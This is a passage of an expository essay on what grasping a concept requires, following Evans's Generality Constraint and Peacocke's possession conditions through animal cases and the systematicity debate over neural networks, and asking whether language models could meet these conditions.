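# What grasping a concept requires, and whether artificial systems could meet it

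## Concepts, thoughts and what it means to grasp one

Most philosophers use "concept" to mean a constituent of thoughts. Someone who thinks that dogs bark uses a concept of dogs and a concept of barking, and can use the first again in thinking that dogs need exercise. To grasp, or possess, a concept is to have the abilities needed to think thoughts that contain it. Philosophers disagree about what those abilities are. Gareth Evans and Christopher Peacocke, two British philosophers of the late twentieth century, gave some of the most detailed answers, with human thinkers in mind. Computer programs can now write fluently about dogs, planets and people, which raises the question of whether such a program could meet Evans's and Peacocke's conditions.

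Evans (1946–1980) studied and taught at Oxford and died of cancer at 34. His main book, *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), is about what it takes to think and speak of particular things, such as a dog in front of us, ourselves, or a person we have only heard of. Putnam reports in *A Technical Philosopher*, his review of the book, that Evans rewrote the introduction and the first two chapters in his last months and that the philosopher John McDowell completed the rest from his notes.

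The main thesis of Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) is that a concept's identity is determined by what a thinker must do, or be disposed to do, to possess it. Peacocke calls a statement of that requirement a possession condition, and he worked on possession conditions for logical concepts such as *and*, perceptual concepts and the concept of belief.

### Why thoughts have parts

Suppose someone looks across a street and thinks, "That dog is brown." The thought is true if the dog is brown and false if it is not. Thinking it seems to require both singling out the dog and thinking of something as brown, and either can occur without the other. The same person can notice that the dog is limping, or think that a fence is brown. In Evans's example, thinking that John is happy has something in common with thinking that Harry is happy, and something else in common with thinking that John is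 sad.

Lievers, in *The Structure of Thoughts*, lays the argument out in steps. A thought is the smallest unit of content that can be true or false. A thought about an object is true if the object has the property that the thinker takes it to have. So the thinker must be able to identify the object and identify it again later, which involves the idea that the object goes on existing while nobody perceives it. The thinker must also be able to think of the object as having the property. A list of the object and the property is not a thought, since "that dog, brown" is neither true nor false. Peter Strawson, who taught Evans, therefore added a third element, which is assigning the general concept to the particular thing.

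The argument is less secure than it looks because many philosophers no longer believe that people think in sentences. Without that belief, the structure of a sentence proves little about the structure of the thought it expresses. Lievers thinks a structured sentence could conceivably express a thought with no structure, or one with far more than a subject and a predicate. Strawson had explained the structure of thoughts through the structure of the sentences that express them. Evans instead explained the structure of sentences through that of thoughts, so he needed a reason, drawn from thinking itself, to believe that thoughts are structured. He found it in the requirement that a thought's parts be free to recombine, which he called the Generality Constraint.

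Memory and disagreement provide a simpler argument for the same view. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) points out, a person could not recall anything unless their present concepts overlapped with their earlier ones, and two people whose words expressed different concepts would have only a verbal dispute. Thoughts must therefore share elements, both within one person and between people, but this leaves open whether those elements are anything like words.

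### Sense and reference

The German logician Gottlob Frege (1848–1925) gave the classic argument that a concept is more than the thing it picks out. Greek astronomers called the bright body in the western sky after sunset Hesperus and the one in the eastern sky before dawn Phosphorus. Both are the planet Venus. Anyone can know without observation that Hesperus is Hesperus, but it took observation to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. A person who did not know this could believe that Hesperus is a planet and deny that Phosphorus is, without making a mistake in logic. If each name contributed only the planet to the thought, the two identity statements would express the same thought and could not differ in how they are known. Frege concluded that a name has both a *reference* (the planet) and a *sense*, the way the name presents the planet.

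Peacocke bases his test for telling concepts apart on this. Suppose two complete contents differ only in that one has concept C where the other has concept D. If one could be informative to a thinker and the other could not, C and D are different concepts. By this test, *now* and *6 o'clock* differ even at six o'clock, and so do the concept *circular* that one applies by looking and the geometer's concept, defined in terms of points at an equal distance from a centre. Margolis and Laurence (2023) note in their encyclopedia survey *Concepts* that Frege used the word "concept" for what predicates refer to, not for senses. Later writers, including Peacocke, use it for senses.

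Gareth Evans accepted Fregean senses but denied that all reference to particular things depends on descriptions, such as "the bright body in the west after sunset". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evans, Gareth (1946–80)* (1998), readers often take a Fregean outlook to imply that it does. Grush's *Introduction*, a survey of Evans's doctrines, reports his argument about phrases like "that dog". A person could fully understand any description of the dog and still fail to realise that the dog over there fits it. So there must be ways of thinking of a thing that do not consist in describing it, such as keeping it in view. If Evans is right, even many true descriptions of a dog may not enable anyone to think of it as *that dog*.

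### What kind of thing a concept is

Margolis and Laurence sort the answers into three groups. The default answer in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations, which are particular items in the mind or brain that stand for things, somewhat as words do. Suppose Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and concludes that Dave is taller than Ben. On this view, each belief is a structure of symbols, and the way the symbols fit together explains why the first two beliefs lead to the third. It also explains how a finite brain can produce an unlimited number of thoughts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that people have beliefs they have never represented to themselves, such as the belief that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats.

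Other philosophers hold that concepts are abilities. On this account, having the concept *cat* might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Michael Dummett defended this view with a regress argument. If a word has meaning because it calls up a mental item, we still have to explain what makes that item stand for cats, and adding another mental item only postpones the question. Critics usually reply that abilities need explaining too. A theory that mentions only abilities explains little about how a person can think a thought nobody has had before, and the best explanation of the ability may be a system of internal representations.

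Peacocke holds the remaining view, that concepts are abstract objects, namely Frege's senses. He gives two reasons against identifying concepts with mental representations. First, two people can share a concept even though their minds represent it differently. Second, there may be concepts that no human will ever acquire, because they are too hard or because the sun will destroy the earth first, but a mental representation does not seem able to exist if it is in nobody's mind. Margolis and Laurence answer that representations come in types, as words do, and that a type can exist before anyone has produced an instance of it.

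Critics of the abstract view ask in turn how a mind can grasp an object that exists outside space and time and has no effects. "Grasping" is a metaphor, and its literal meaning needs explaining.

Peacocke's book largely attempts this. He distinguishes abstract concepts by what a thinker must be like to possess them, so his account of concepts depends on his account of grasping them. Evans doesn't fit neatly into any of the three groups. He understands a sense as a way of thinking of a thing, and he treats the thought that the dog is brown as the joint product of two abilities, the ability to think of the dog (which he calls an Idea of it) and the ability to think of something as brown. For both philosophers, then, whether a candidate thinker grasps a concept depends on what it can do and how it does it. We can take up that question before the dispute about the nature of concepts is settled.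 Margolis and Laurence show that each of the three views has its own version of a similar question, whether there can be concepts without language.

### What a concept represents and what it takes to have it

What a concept refers to and what a thinker needs in order to have it are separate questions, and they may have different answers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a concept from the *conceptions* that go with it, meaning the information a person uses to sort things and draw inferences. Psychologists once hoped that a single body of information, such as a definition, would both enable people to recognise birds and determine which things are birds. Experiments gave evidence against this. People draw on typical features, remembered examples and small theories, depending on the occasion, and they make mistakes with all of them. Someone who believes that arthritis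 can occur in muscles must still be thinking about arthritis in order to be wrong about it.

Many philosophers therefore explain reference by some relation between the thinker and the world, such as a causal link, and leave the thinker's beliefs out of it. Peacocke instead starts with what it takes for a thinker to have a concept. He writes that "a theory of concepts should be a theory of concept possession", a line Jerry Fodor quotes in *Unpacking a dog*, his review of Peacocke's book in the London Review of Books. Fodor rejected the whole approach but conceded that Peacocke meant something substantial by the slogan. Peacocke wants a possession condition that tells us something about the concept, so it isn't enough to say that the concept *dog* is the one a person has when they have the concept *dog*. He proposes, for example, that a thinker with the concept *and* must find certain inferences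 compelling because of their form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the open questions whether there is only one way to possess a given concept and whether possession requires complete understanding.

### Being about something

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*, a term that has no special connection with intending to do things. A belief about a dog and a wish for a dog both have it, but a stone does not. A thought's content is what it represents as being so.

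It is hard to say what makes a physical state represent something, and simple answers fail to account for error. Suppose that flies cause a state in a frog's brain that makes the frog snap its tongue, and that bees sometimes cause it too. If a state represented whatever caused it, this one would represent flies-or-bees and could never be mistaken. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use this example to argue that a real representation must be capable of being wrong, so a theory of content has to supply a standard of correctness as well as a cause.

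A *singular thought* is about one particular object. An example is the thought that *that* dog is brown, which a person might have while looking at a dog. If an identical-looking dog had been standing there instead, the person's thought would have been about a different animal. By contrast, the thought that the oldest dog in Lisbon is brown concerns whichever dog is the oldest, and a person can think it without knowing which dog that is. Evans held that some singular thoughts can't exist without their objects, so if there is no dog, the person has no such thought, even if it seems to them that they do.

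Talking about an object is also different from thinking about it, and Evans distinguished the two strictly. Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, illustrates the difference with a person who silently repeats a sentence in a language she does not understand. The sentence may contain a name that refers to somebody, but repeating it hardly gives her a belief about him. Sainsbury (2025), in *“Adequate Ideas” and Proper Names*, finds a tension in Evans's view, which makes it easy to refer to somebody by name but demanding to think about them, even though using a name might seem to be one way of coming to think about somebody. The distinction matters a great deal for programs that learn from text, because using names to refer is the achievement most clearly within their reach.

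### Having thoughts and being described as having them

Dennett describes a chess-playing computer that people naturally describe as thinking it should get its queen out early. This description helps predict its moves, but the program contains no representation with that content. Dennett took such cases to show that a system can have attitudes without having internal symbols that match them. Someone who believes in mental representations can instead conclude that a description may be useful without being literally true.

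The debate about present-day AI divides in the same way. Millière and Buckner describe a fictionalist view, on which talk of a program's beliefs is a convenient pretence, and a more realist view, on which such talk is warranted if it best explains what the program does. On the realist view, a system that behaves in every way as if it had thoughts could hardly lack them. Evans and Peacocke more readily allow that it could, because they think it matters what produces the behaviour. Ned Block's imaginary machine, often called Blockhead, is an example. It holds a conversation by looking up each remark in a vast table of every possible exchange and giving the stored reply. Its remarks about a dog's colour and about the same dog's limp would come from separate entries, with no single ability to think of the dog behind both. By Evans's standard it would have no thought about the dog, however sensible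 its replies. Millière and Buckner stress that actual language models are not Blockheads. They memorise some passages word for word, but they also produce text that was nowhere in their training material.

### What a language model is

A neural network is a computer program made up of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by nerve cells, with a numerical weight on each connection between them. Its rules are learned rather than written by hand: an automatic procedure runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce a measure of error. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict text. It takes a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. It produces sentences by picking a token, adding it to the string and repeating the process. Millière and Buckner describe how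 developers train current models in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and computer code, often trillions of words. In posttraining, developers train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked, so that it follows instructions and holds a conversation. The most advanced models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and developers connect some of them to outside tools and databases. Millière and Buckner warn that it would be a fallacy to infer from the goal of pretraining that such a network only predicts tokens, because that goal shaped the network but does not fully describe what it came to do.

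### The conditions

Five conditions on thinking come out of Evans's and Peacocke's work and the arguments around it:

- The thinker can recombine concepts. Whoever can think that the dog is brown and that the cat is asleep can also think that the dog is asleep and that the cat is brown.
- The thinker knows which object a thought is about, in the sense of being able to tell it from all other things. Evans calls this Russell's Principle, after Bertrand Russell.
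- For some thoughts and some concepts, the thinker is in perceptual contact with the world, as one must be to think of a dog as *that dog*.
- The thinker draws certain inferences for reasons, and does not merely arrive at the right conclusion by some other route.
- Something gives the thinker's concepts their reference, whether that is a history of learning, a link to the things themselves or the language of a community.

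## Recombining concepts: Evans's Generality Constraint

Evans's Generality Constraint requires that all thought allow concepts to be freely recombined. *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (Clapp and Duhau, 2011) examines his wording closely. Evans held that anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must be able to think of *a* as having each of the other properties they have a conception of. They must also be able to think that *b* is *F*, for every object *b* of which they have an Idea, meaning the ability to think of that object.

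Suppose a woman can think that the dog is brown. She also has an Idea of the cat and the concept of being asleep. Her two Ideas and two concepts of properties give four thoughts:

| | brown | asleep |
|---|---|---|
| **the dog** | The dog is brown. | The dog is asleep. |
| **the cat** | The cat is brown. | The cat is asleep. |

She starts with the thought that the dog is brown. Since she has a conception of being asleep, she must be able to think that the dog is asleep, and since she has an Idea of the cat, she must be able to think that the cat is brown. Applying the requirement to either of these thoughts shows that she must also be able to think that the cat is asleep. Evans described a thought as lying at the intersection of two series. For the thought that the dog is brown, these are a row of thoughts about the dog and a column of thoughts that something is brown. A person with ten Ideas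 and ten concepts of properties has twenty abilities and can think a hundred thoughts, and learning one more property concept adds ten more.

The constraint concerns only what the woman can think. She does not have to believe that the cat is brown, or ever consider whether it is. She also does not have to be able to think anything corresponding to "is is brown", because the constraint covers only well-formed combinations.

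Clapp and Duhau point out that Evans's letters must stand for the constituents of thoughts, although he wrote as if they stood for objects and properties. This matters when someone has two ways of thinking of one object. A Greek astronomer who had not discovered that Hesperus is Phosphorus needed two rows in the table for the planet Venus, and had to be able to complete both.

### Thoughts as exercises of abilities

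Evans held that the structure of a thought lies in the abilities that the thinker exercises in having it. The thought has parts because these abilities are separate and the thinker also exercises each of them in other thoughts. Evans did not claim that someone who thinks that John is happy has anything like the word "happy" in his head. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor, who believe that people think in an inner code of symbols, can argue that the symbols best explain how thinkers recombine concepts, but someone can accept the constraint without accepting this further claim.

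Evans's view affects what would count as evidence of structure. If thinking of the dog is a single ability, people should gain and lose it as a whole. A woman who meets the dog for the first time can immediately think of it as brown, as asleep, and as anything else she can think a dog to be. If she forgets the dog, she loses all of these thoughts. Someone who had merely memorised four sentences could learn or forget each separately. We should therefore expect a thinker with separate abilities to manage all the combinations, but a system that manages them all may still lack the abilities, as Block's lookup table would.

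### Arguments for the constraint

The usual argument for the constraint is that we explain how somebody can think both that John is happy and that Harry is happy by pointing to an ability exercised in both thoughts. If the supposed ability worked only with John, we would have no reason to call it an ability to think of things as happy. The person would have one unstructured ability, to think that John is happy. Martin Davies imagined a creature with a detector for hawks diving on beetles but no detector for beetles diving on hawks. We need the words "hawk", "dive" and "beetle" to describe what sets the detector off, but the creature may have no separate ability corresponding to any of them.

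This argument establishes less than Evans wanted. It gives a good reason to think that a real constituent must occur in more than one thought, but it does not show that the constituent must combine with every other constituent the thinker has. Someone can have two separate abilities without being able to exercise them together. Many people can swim and can write, for example, but very few can write while swimming. A defender of Evans might answer that thinking of an object and thinking of a property, unlike swimming and writing, can only be exercised together with other abilities of the right kind. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether each can be exercised together with *all* the others.

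Peacocke offered an explanation that could fill the gap: having a concept involves knowing what it is for something to be the concept's referent. Someone with an Idea of the dog knows what it is for a thing to be that dog, and someone with the concept *brown* knows what it is for any given thing to be brown. A person who knows both therefore knows what it would take for the dog to be brown. The knowledge about the dog combines in the same way with knowledge of what it is to be asleep, and the knowledge about brownness combines with knowledge of which thing is the cat. Someone with all the concepts in the table can therefore think the thought in every cell, and the explanation relies only on what each concept involves by itself. It also fits Evans's view, as Clapp and Duhau report it, that entertaining a thought requires knowing what it would be for the thought to be true.

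The explanation works only if a person's knowledge of what it is to be brown covers everything they can think about, and it may not. Someone can know what it is for a dog or a fence to be brown and have no notion of what it would be for a smell to be brown. The philosopher Charles Travis objected that if a thinker must grasp what would make each new combination true, ordinary people fail the constraint. Clapp and Duhau illustrate the difficulty with an example adapted from John Searle. Most readers know roughly what it would be for Obama to have passed the health care bill. "The health care bill passed Obama" is just as grammatical, but without context, a reader can't say what would make it true.

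Such cases have led some philosophers to look for a weaker constraint. A 2010 paper in *The Philosophical Quarterly* set out two arguments for Evans's strong version, raised objections to both, and presented a new argument for a weaker one. The paper concerns the claim that whoever can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think of *a* as having other properties, and of other things as being *F*, for some reasonable range of each. This leaves open which ranges count as reasonable. Evans himself allowed that the constraint might be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms". If human thinkers only approximate to it, a missing combination is not enough to show that a creature has no thoughts. We would need to know how many combinations are missing, and why.

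Clapp and Duhau conclude that Evans's constraint is best treated as a template for many possible principles. Anyone using it must decide what counts as being *able* to think something, what counts as *thinking* it, and which new combinations the thinker must manage. These choices trade off against each other. A version that is strict on all three is implausible even for people, but if all three are lax, the constraint is so easy to meet that it is almost uninformative.

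### Caesar and the prime numbers

Evans limited the range of combinations in a footnote, which added a "proviso about the categorical appropriateness of the predicates to the subjects". Clapp and Duhau connect this proviso with what Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake, which is treating something as if it belonged to a kind that it does not belong to. On this reading, the constraint does not require someone who can think about Caesar, and can think that two is a prime number, to be able to think that Caesar is a prime number.

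The philosopher Elisabeth Camp thinks Evans should have left the proviso out. She points out that absurd sentences often have consequences. If Caesar is a prime number, then at least one prime number crossed the Rubicon. People rely on such consequences when they interpret metaphors. When Macbeth calls life a walking shadow, the audience works out that if it were one, it would have no substance of its own and would soon be gone. Camp sees no good reason to say that a sentence lacks truth conditions when we can draw inferences from it. On her view, a competent thinker can, and ought to be able to, grasp the thought that Caesar is a prime number, presumably as a plain falsehood.

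Some philosophers reply that people can use nonsense in many ways without making it meaningful. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with category mistakes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* describes syntactic, semantic and pragmatic explanations. Evans needed his proviso only if a category mistake such as "Caesar is a prime number" is well formed but expresses no thought. If the sentence breaks a rule of syntax, the restriction to well-formed combinations already excludes it. If it is meaningful and merely a strange thing to say, as the pragmatic explanation holds, there is nothing to exclude.

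A restriction on categories can also make the constraint too easy to satisfy. Suppose a creature could think of dogs as brown but never of cats as brown. Its defender could say that brownness is not appropriate to cats, as the creature understands them, and the creature would no longer count as failing the constraint. Clapp and Duhau observe, in discussing Fodor, that anyone who appeals to category mistakes must define them without relying on which thoughts happen to recombine. Camp's unrestricted version avoids this problem but demands more of every thinker.

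### Thinking without a prompt

Camp also argues for a reading of "able" on which, as Clapp and Duhau summarise it, a creature is able to think a thought only if it can think it independently of any particular stimulus. We can therefore distinguish two grades of recombination. At the lower grade, something in the surroundings prompts the new combination, as when an animal that has seen sleeping dogs but never a sleeping cat comes across one and represents it as asleep. At the higher grade, the animal can form this thought while the cat is out of sight and use it, for instance to work out that the food in the next room is unguarded.

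Some animal signalling systems show how little structure a creature needs to respond to the right things. Camp describes vervet monkeys as having a representation for each type of predator, each of which leads to a suitable type of action. The representations form a system, but she calls its systematicity thin because each type is an independent unit. A monkey could have all of these representations but no element that stands for a predator and can be reused in the thought that the predator has gone away.

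People have representations like this too. English speakers hear a sharp difference between /r/ and /l/, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, hearing /r/ does not require a representation of the sound that they could use in deliberate thinking. Even reliably sorting things into categories is therefore weak evidence of having a concept. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as Plug-and-Play Devices*, observes that research on concepts has concentrated on sorting because psychologists design their experiments around responses to a stimulus. He considers it just as important that people use concepts to work out what to do, or what is true, when nothing they currently perceive prompts them.

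Quilty-Dunn denies that concepts must be independent of stimuli. Following Fodor, he prefers the view that a concept is a representation of a certain sort and that having one requires no particular ability. He also cites experimental evidence that our perceptual representations of objects have the structure of propositions, and that this structure develops before a creature can use it in inference. An infant might then have concepts that it can use only in perception. Quilty-Dunn and Camp could agree about everything the infant can do and still disagree about whether to call its representations concepts. If grasping a concept means having the abilities needed to think with it, as it does for Evans, Camp's higher grade is the more informative test, because a creature restricted to the lower grade could not wonder about anything absent.

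### Bees, wasps and pigeons

Philosophers have tested the constraint's strength most thoroughly on animals. Some make it a condition for having a mind at all. On this view, which Peter Carruthers describes in *Invertebrate Minds*, a creature with the concepts *F*, *G*, *a* and *b* must be able to think every possible combination of them. This view matters to Carruthers because he argues in *On Being Simple Minded* that ants and bees have minds.

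*Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)* (Carruthers, 2009) opens with the Australian digger wasp. The female builds a tower topped with a bell over the hole where she lays her eggs, which protects them from a parasitic wasp. Using her body as a measuring stick, she starts the bell once the tower is three body lengths high. Carruthers holds that concepts are the building blocks of thought, so a creature that cannot think has none. If reaching the right height merely ends one stage of the wasp's routine and starts the next, she registers the length but has no thought that it is part of, and so lacks the concept *three body lengths*.

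Honeybees are a harder case. In an example from Carruthers that Clapp and Duhau quote, a bee can think that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive, and that the brood chamber, where the colony raises its young, is now above it. But it might be unable to think that there is nectar 200 metres north of the brood chamber. The bee navigates by the sun outside the hive and by gravity and smell in the dark inside it, and it may have no way to combine the two kinds of spatial representation in one thought. If the constraint required every combination to be possible, bees would not have concepts, and Carruthers thinks that most or all other animals very likely wouldn't either. He considers this requirement ill-motivated and defends a weaker version, which requires only that some recombinations be possible. He thinks that bees meet it and therefore have genuine concepts.

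In *Do honeybees have concepts?*, Aguilera Dreyse (2011) replies to Carruthers that honeybees do not satisfy the constraint. He adds that they also fail a requirement of concept individuation, which concerns what makes a representation one particular concept and not another. Clapp and Duhau object instead that Carruthers concedes too much, since even the strong version of the constraint doesn't exclude bees. If the bee has two separate systems of representation, each with its own grammar, a mixture of the two is not well formed in either. The bee's inability to produce the mixture is then no more a failure than an English speaker's inability to think "is is brown".

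Clapp and Duhau do not discuss a problem with the objection from separate systems. Anyone could explain away any gap in a creature's thinking by claiming that it has two systems, so we would need independent evidence that the systems are separate. Evans also stated his constraint for thinkers, not for systems inside them. If the bee is one thinker with an Idea of the brood chamber and a conception of lying north of something, it should be able to combine them, whatever systems underlie them. If it cannot, we have some reason to doubt that it has both. In experiments, however, honeybees that had learned to choose the colour matching a sample went on to match odours without further training, which suggests that what they learned about sameness was not tied to one sense. But the bees were responding to a stimulus in front of them, so the result is evidence only for the lower of Camp's two grades.

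The philosopher Jacob Beck uses a different kind of failure to argue that some useful mental states are not conceptual. People and many other animals have a system that estimates how many items are in a group without counting them. According to *The Architecture of Higher Thought* (2020), the system can tell two groups apart only if the ratio between their sizes is large enough. This roughly follows Weber's law, a principle from the psychology of perception that the smallest difference a creature can notice grows in proportion to the quantities it is comparing. The system is not part of sight, hearing or any other single sense, but its calculations fall far short of an adult's arithmetic.

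An example shows why such a system might break the constraint. Suppose a pigeon can tell two numbers of dots apart only when the smaller is at most four fifths of the larger. It can then represent 8 dots as fewer than 10, and 9 dots as fewer than 12. So it seems to have ways of representing 8, 9, and the relation "fewer than". If it could recombine these freely, it could also represent 8 dots as fewer than 9, but it cannot, because 8 is more than four fifths of 9.

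Beck (2011), in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, takes the constraint to be a condition on any mental state with conceptual content. According to *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content*, he concludes from animals' performance on certain discrimination tasks that their states of this kind fail the condition and are therefore nonconceptual. The latter paper replies that pigeons probably lack concepts of numbers but could have "numerical-ish" concepts, which represent amounts and could meet the constraint. In the made-up example, our descriptions would then be mistaken. If the pigeon's state represents something like *roughly eight*, which overlaps almost completely with *roughly nine*, the pigeon never had two clearly distinct constituents that it failed to combine.

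The reply is a useful warning against reading our own concepts into an animal and then blaming it for not combining them. It also makes the constraint harder to apply, because we can explain any pattern of failure by attributing vaguer concepts to the animal. Such an explanation is useful only if we can use the vaguer concepts to predict further successes and failures. For the pigeon, we would need to predict which other comparisons it can make, and whether it can think of *roughly eight* things in any way besides comparing them with another amount.

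### From the weakest version to the strongest

These disputes yield a series of versions that we can apply to a machine. Each adds a demand to the one before it.

1. **Separate responses.** The system has a different internal state for each of several kinds of thing, and each state leads to a suitable response. The states have no parts in common. Camp's thin systematicity is of this kind, and a program that sorts photographs into dogs and cats might have no more than this.
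2. **Some recombination.** At least some of the system's states have parts that also occur in other combinations. This corresponds to Carruthers's weak version. A machine that has represented the dog as brown and the cat as asleep would pass if it could also represent the dog as asleep, even if it could do nothing with the thought that the cat is brown.
3. **Wide recombination when prompted.** The system can form most of the sensible combinations of its constituents when a question or a scene calls for them. The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck states the constraint in roughly this strength, since on Heck's formulation a thinker can "typically" form the new thoughts.
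4. **Wide recombination without a prompt.** The system also forms new combinations that nothing in its input presents to it, and uses them in reasoning or planning. This is Camp's higher grade. We could give a robot the task of moving a food bowl and see whether it considers that the cat might be asleep, although nobody has mentioned this.
5. **Every appropriate recombination.** There are no gaps except where a category mistake would result. This is Evans's official version, which he thought people might meet only approximately.
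6. **Every grammatical recombination.** The system can think even that Caesar is a prime number, and can draw the consequences. This is the constraint with the proviso removed, as Camp recommends.

How hard these versions are to meet depends on what counts as thinking something. If producing or recognising a grammatical sentence is enough, a language model can easily meet most of them. If a thinker must know what it would be for the thought to be true, even the second version is hard to meet, and the example of the health care bill suggests that even people do not meet the sixth.

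The distinction between prompted and unprompted thought is also hard to apply to language models, because they normally produce text in response to other text. A fair test of the fourth version would use a prompt that neither contains the new combination nor asks for it, and would set a task that the model could complete only by arriving at that combination. The combinations would also have to be ones that are unlikely to appear in the model's training data. "Caesar is a prime number" is a poor choice, since philosophers have been writing about that sentence for decades. Even success with unfamiliar combinations would leave Evans's question partly open. He wanted to know whether a single ability to think of the dog lies behind every thought in the dog's row, and finding out requires examining the network's internal processes as well as the sentences it produces.

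## Whether neural networks recombine concepts

Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used this fact to argue that neural networks could not explain human thought. They used the term *systematicity* for the general pattern that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think others made from the same parts. *Connectionism* was the name at the time for the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the older, classical view that thinking, like the work of a digital computer, consists of operations on structured symbols.

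*Talking Our Way to Systematicity* (Salje, 2019) describes the idea that thoughts have freely recombinable parts as a close descendant of Evans's Generality Constraint. But Evans said what a state must be like to count as a thought, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn put forward a fact about minds that any theory of mind has to explain. If we found a person who could think only one of the two thoughts about John and the girl, Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim would be false. Evans would ask whether that person really had a thought with those parts.

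### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument begins with language. A tourist with a phrase book could learn to say in English that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that sentences have parts. Someone who knows that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, and who knows "John", "the girl" and "loves", can understand four sentences, including "John loves John". If sentences had no parts, understanding one would not imply understanding another, just as knowing "rabbit" does not imply knowing "tree".

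They then applied the same reasoning to thought. To think something is to be in a state that represents it. If the states for the two thoughts about John and the girl consist of the same parts in different arrangements, that would explain why the two abilities go together. Fodor and Pylyshyn saw no other explanation, so they concluded that people think in an inner code of symbols, a *language of thought*. They expected animals to have systematic representations too. An animal without them might learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but be unable to learn to choose a triangle larger than a square, and they were willing to bet that animals are rarely like that.

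They thought networks offered no such explanation. Suppose a network represents John's loving the girl by switching on three units: one for John as the lover, one for loving, and one for the girl as the beloved. To represent the girl's loving John, it would need a separate unit for John as the beloved, and having the first three units doesn't guarantee that it has one. A designer could solve this by wiring the network to work as a symbol-processing machine, but then the symbols would explain its thinking and the network would only be the hardware. Millière and Buckner describe this as a dilemma in which networks either fail to capture systematicity or merely implement a classical system. Only failure would be a problem for our question, because if a network implemented a system of symbols, we would know how it met Evans's condition.

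The argument's weakest step is its assumption that no rival explanation exists. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves note that a thought can have parts even if its mental representation has no syntactic structure, so an explanation without inner sentences remains possible.

### A network that binds colours to things

Connectionists replied that they did have structured representations. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed to many attempts to build them into networks, and concluded that structure could not be the main point of disagreement. The best-known proposal came from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* credits him with inventing tensor-product methods, which let a network store symbolic information at known "locations" and retrieve it.

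A ripe tomato has a red skin and hangs on a green plant. A network that only switches on its units for *red*, *green*, *skin* and *plant* cannot distinguish this from a green tomato on a red plant. To tell the two apart, it must also bind *red* to *skin* and *green* to *plant*.

In a tensor-product network, each item is a pattern of activity, which we can write as a list of numbers. Suppose the patterns are as follows:

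- *red* = (5, 10)
- *green* = (10, −5)
- *skin* = (0.6, 0.8)
- *plant* = (0.8, −0.6)

To bind a colour to a thing, the network multiplies each number in the colour's pattern by each number in the thing's pattern. If the pattern for *red* is (5, 10) and the pattern for *skin* is (0.6, 0.8), the products are 3, 4, 6 and 8, which are the activities of four units. The network represents two bindings at once by adding their patterns together.

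| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *red* bound to *skin* | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| *green* bound to *plant* | 8 | −6 | −4 | 3 |
| **both together** | 11 | −2 | 2 | 11 |
| **the colours swapped** | 10 | 5 | 5 | −10 |

The swapped arrangement produces a different pattern, so the network no longer confuses the two tomatoes. It can also recover what it stored. To find the colour of the skin, it multiplies units 1 and 2 by the numbers for *skin* and adds the results, then does the same with units 3 and 4:

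- 11 × 0.6 + (−2) × 0.8 = 5
- 2 × 0.6 + 11 × 0.8 = 10

The answer is (5, 10), the pattern for *red*. The same procedure with the numbers for *plant* gives (10, −5), the pattern for *green*. Recovery is exact here because the patterns for *skin* and *plant* have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If they overlapped, the answer about the skin would include some of the pattern for *green*. The method also needs many units, since binding patterns of 500 numbers to other patterns of 500 numbers takes 250,000.

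Such a network can bind any colour pattern to any thing pattern by one operation, which explains why a network that can represent a red skin can also represent a green one. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, says the central claim behind such models is that networks can have a combinatorial syntax and processes sensitive to it. Whether this answers the challenge is disputed. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) says it has generally been unclear whether the models put forward since 1988 show that the challenge can be met.

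One reason for doubt is that the parts seem to disappear when they are combined. The word "red" appears in the sentence "The skin is red", but the numbers 5 and 10 appear nowhere in the combined pattern (11, −2, 2, 11). A classicist can object that something absent from the pattern cannot explain what the network does. However, the network can recover the pattern for *red* whenever that pattern is needed, and its later steps can respond to the recovered pattern. Evans should have no objection, because he asked for a reusable ability and did not say how a mind must store what it uses.

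### From having a concept to a language of thought

Martin Davies thought that Evans's view of concepts itself leads to a language of thought. In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991), he finds a tension between connectionism and our ordinary conception of ourselves as thinkers. In *Aunty's Argument and Armchair Knowledge* (2004), he describes a version of his argument as "relatively non-empirical". The argument begins with what it is to have a concept, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn begin with what people turn out to be able to think.

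Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the reasoning with the example of someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors, and who appreciates that both are unmarried. With the step about syntax filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. The two inferences are exercises of one capacity, mastery of the concept *bachelor*.
2. One capacity calls for one causal explanation. A single mechanism must take the thinker from any thought that someone is a bachelor to the thought that the person is unmarried. Davies calls this *causal systematicity*.
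3. The mechanism must respond to something that the representations of Oscar's and Elmer's bachelorhood have in common.
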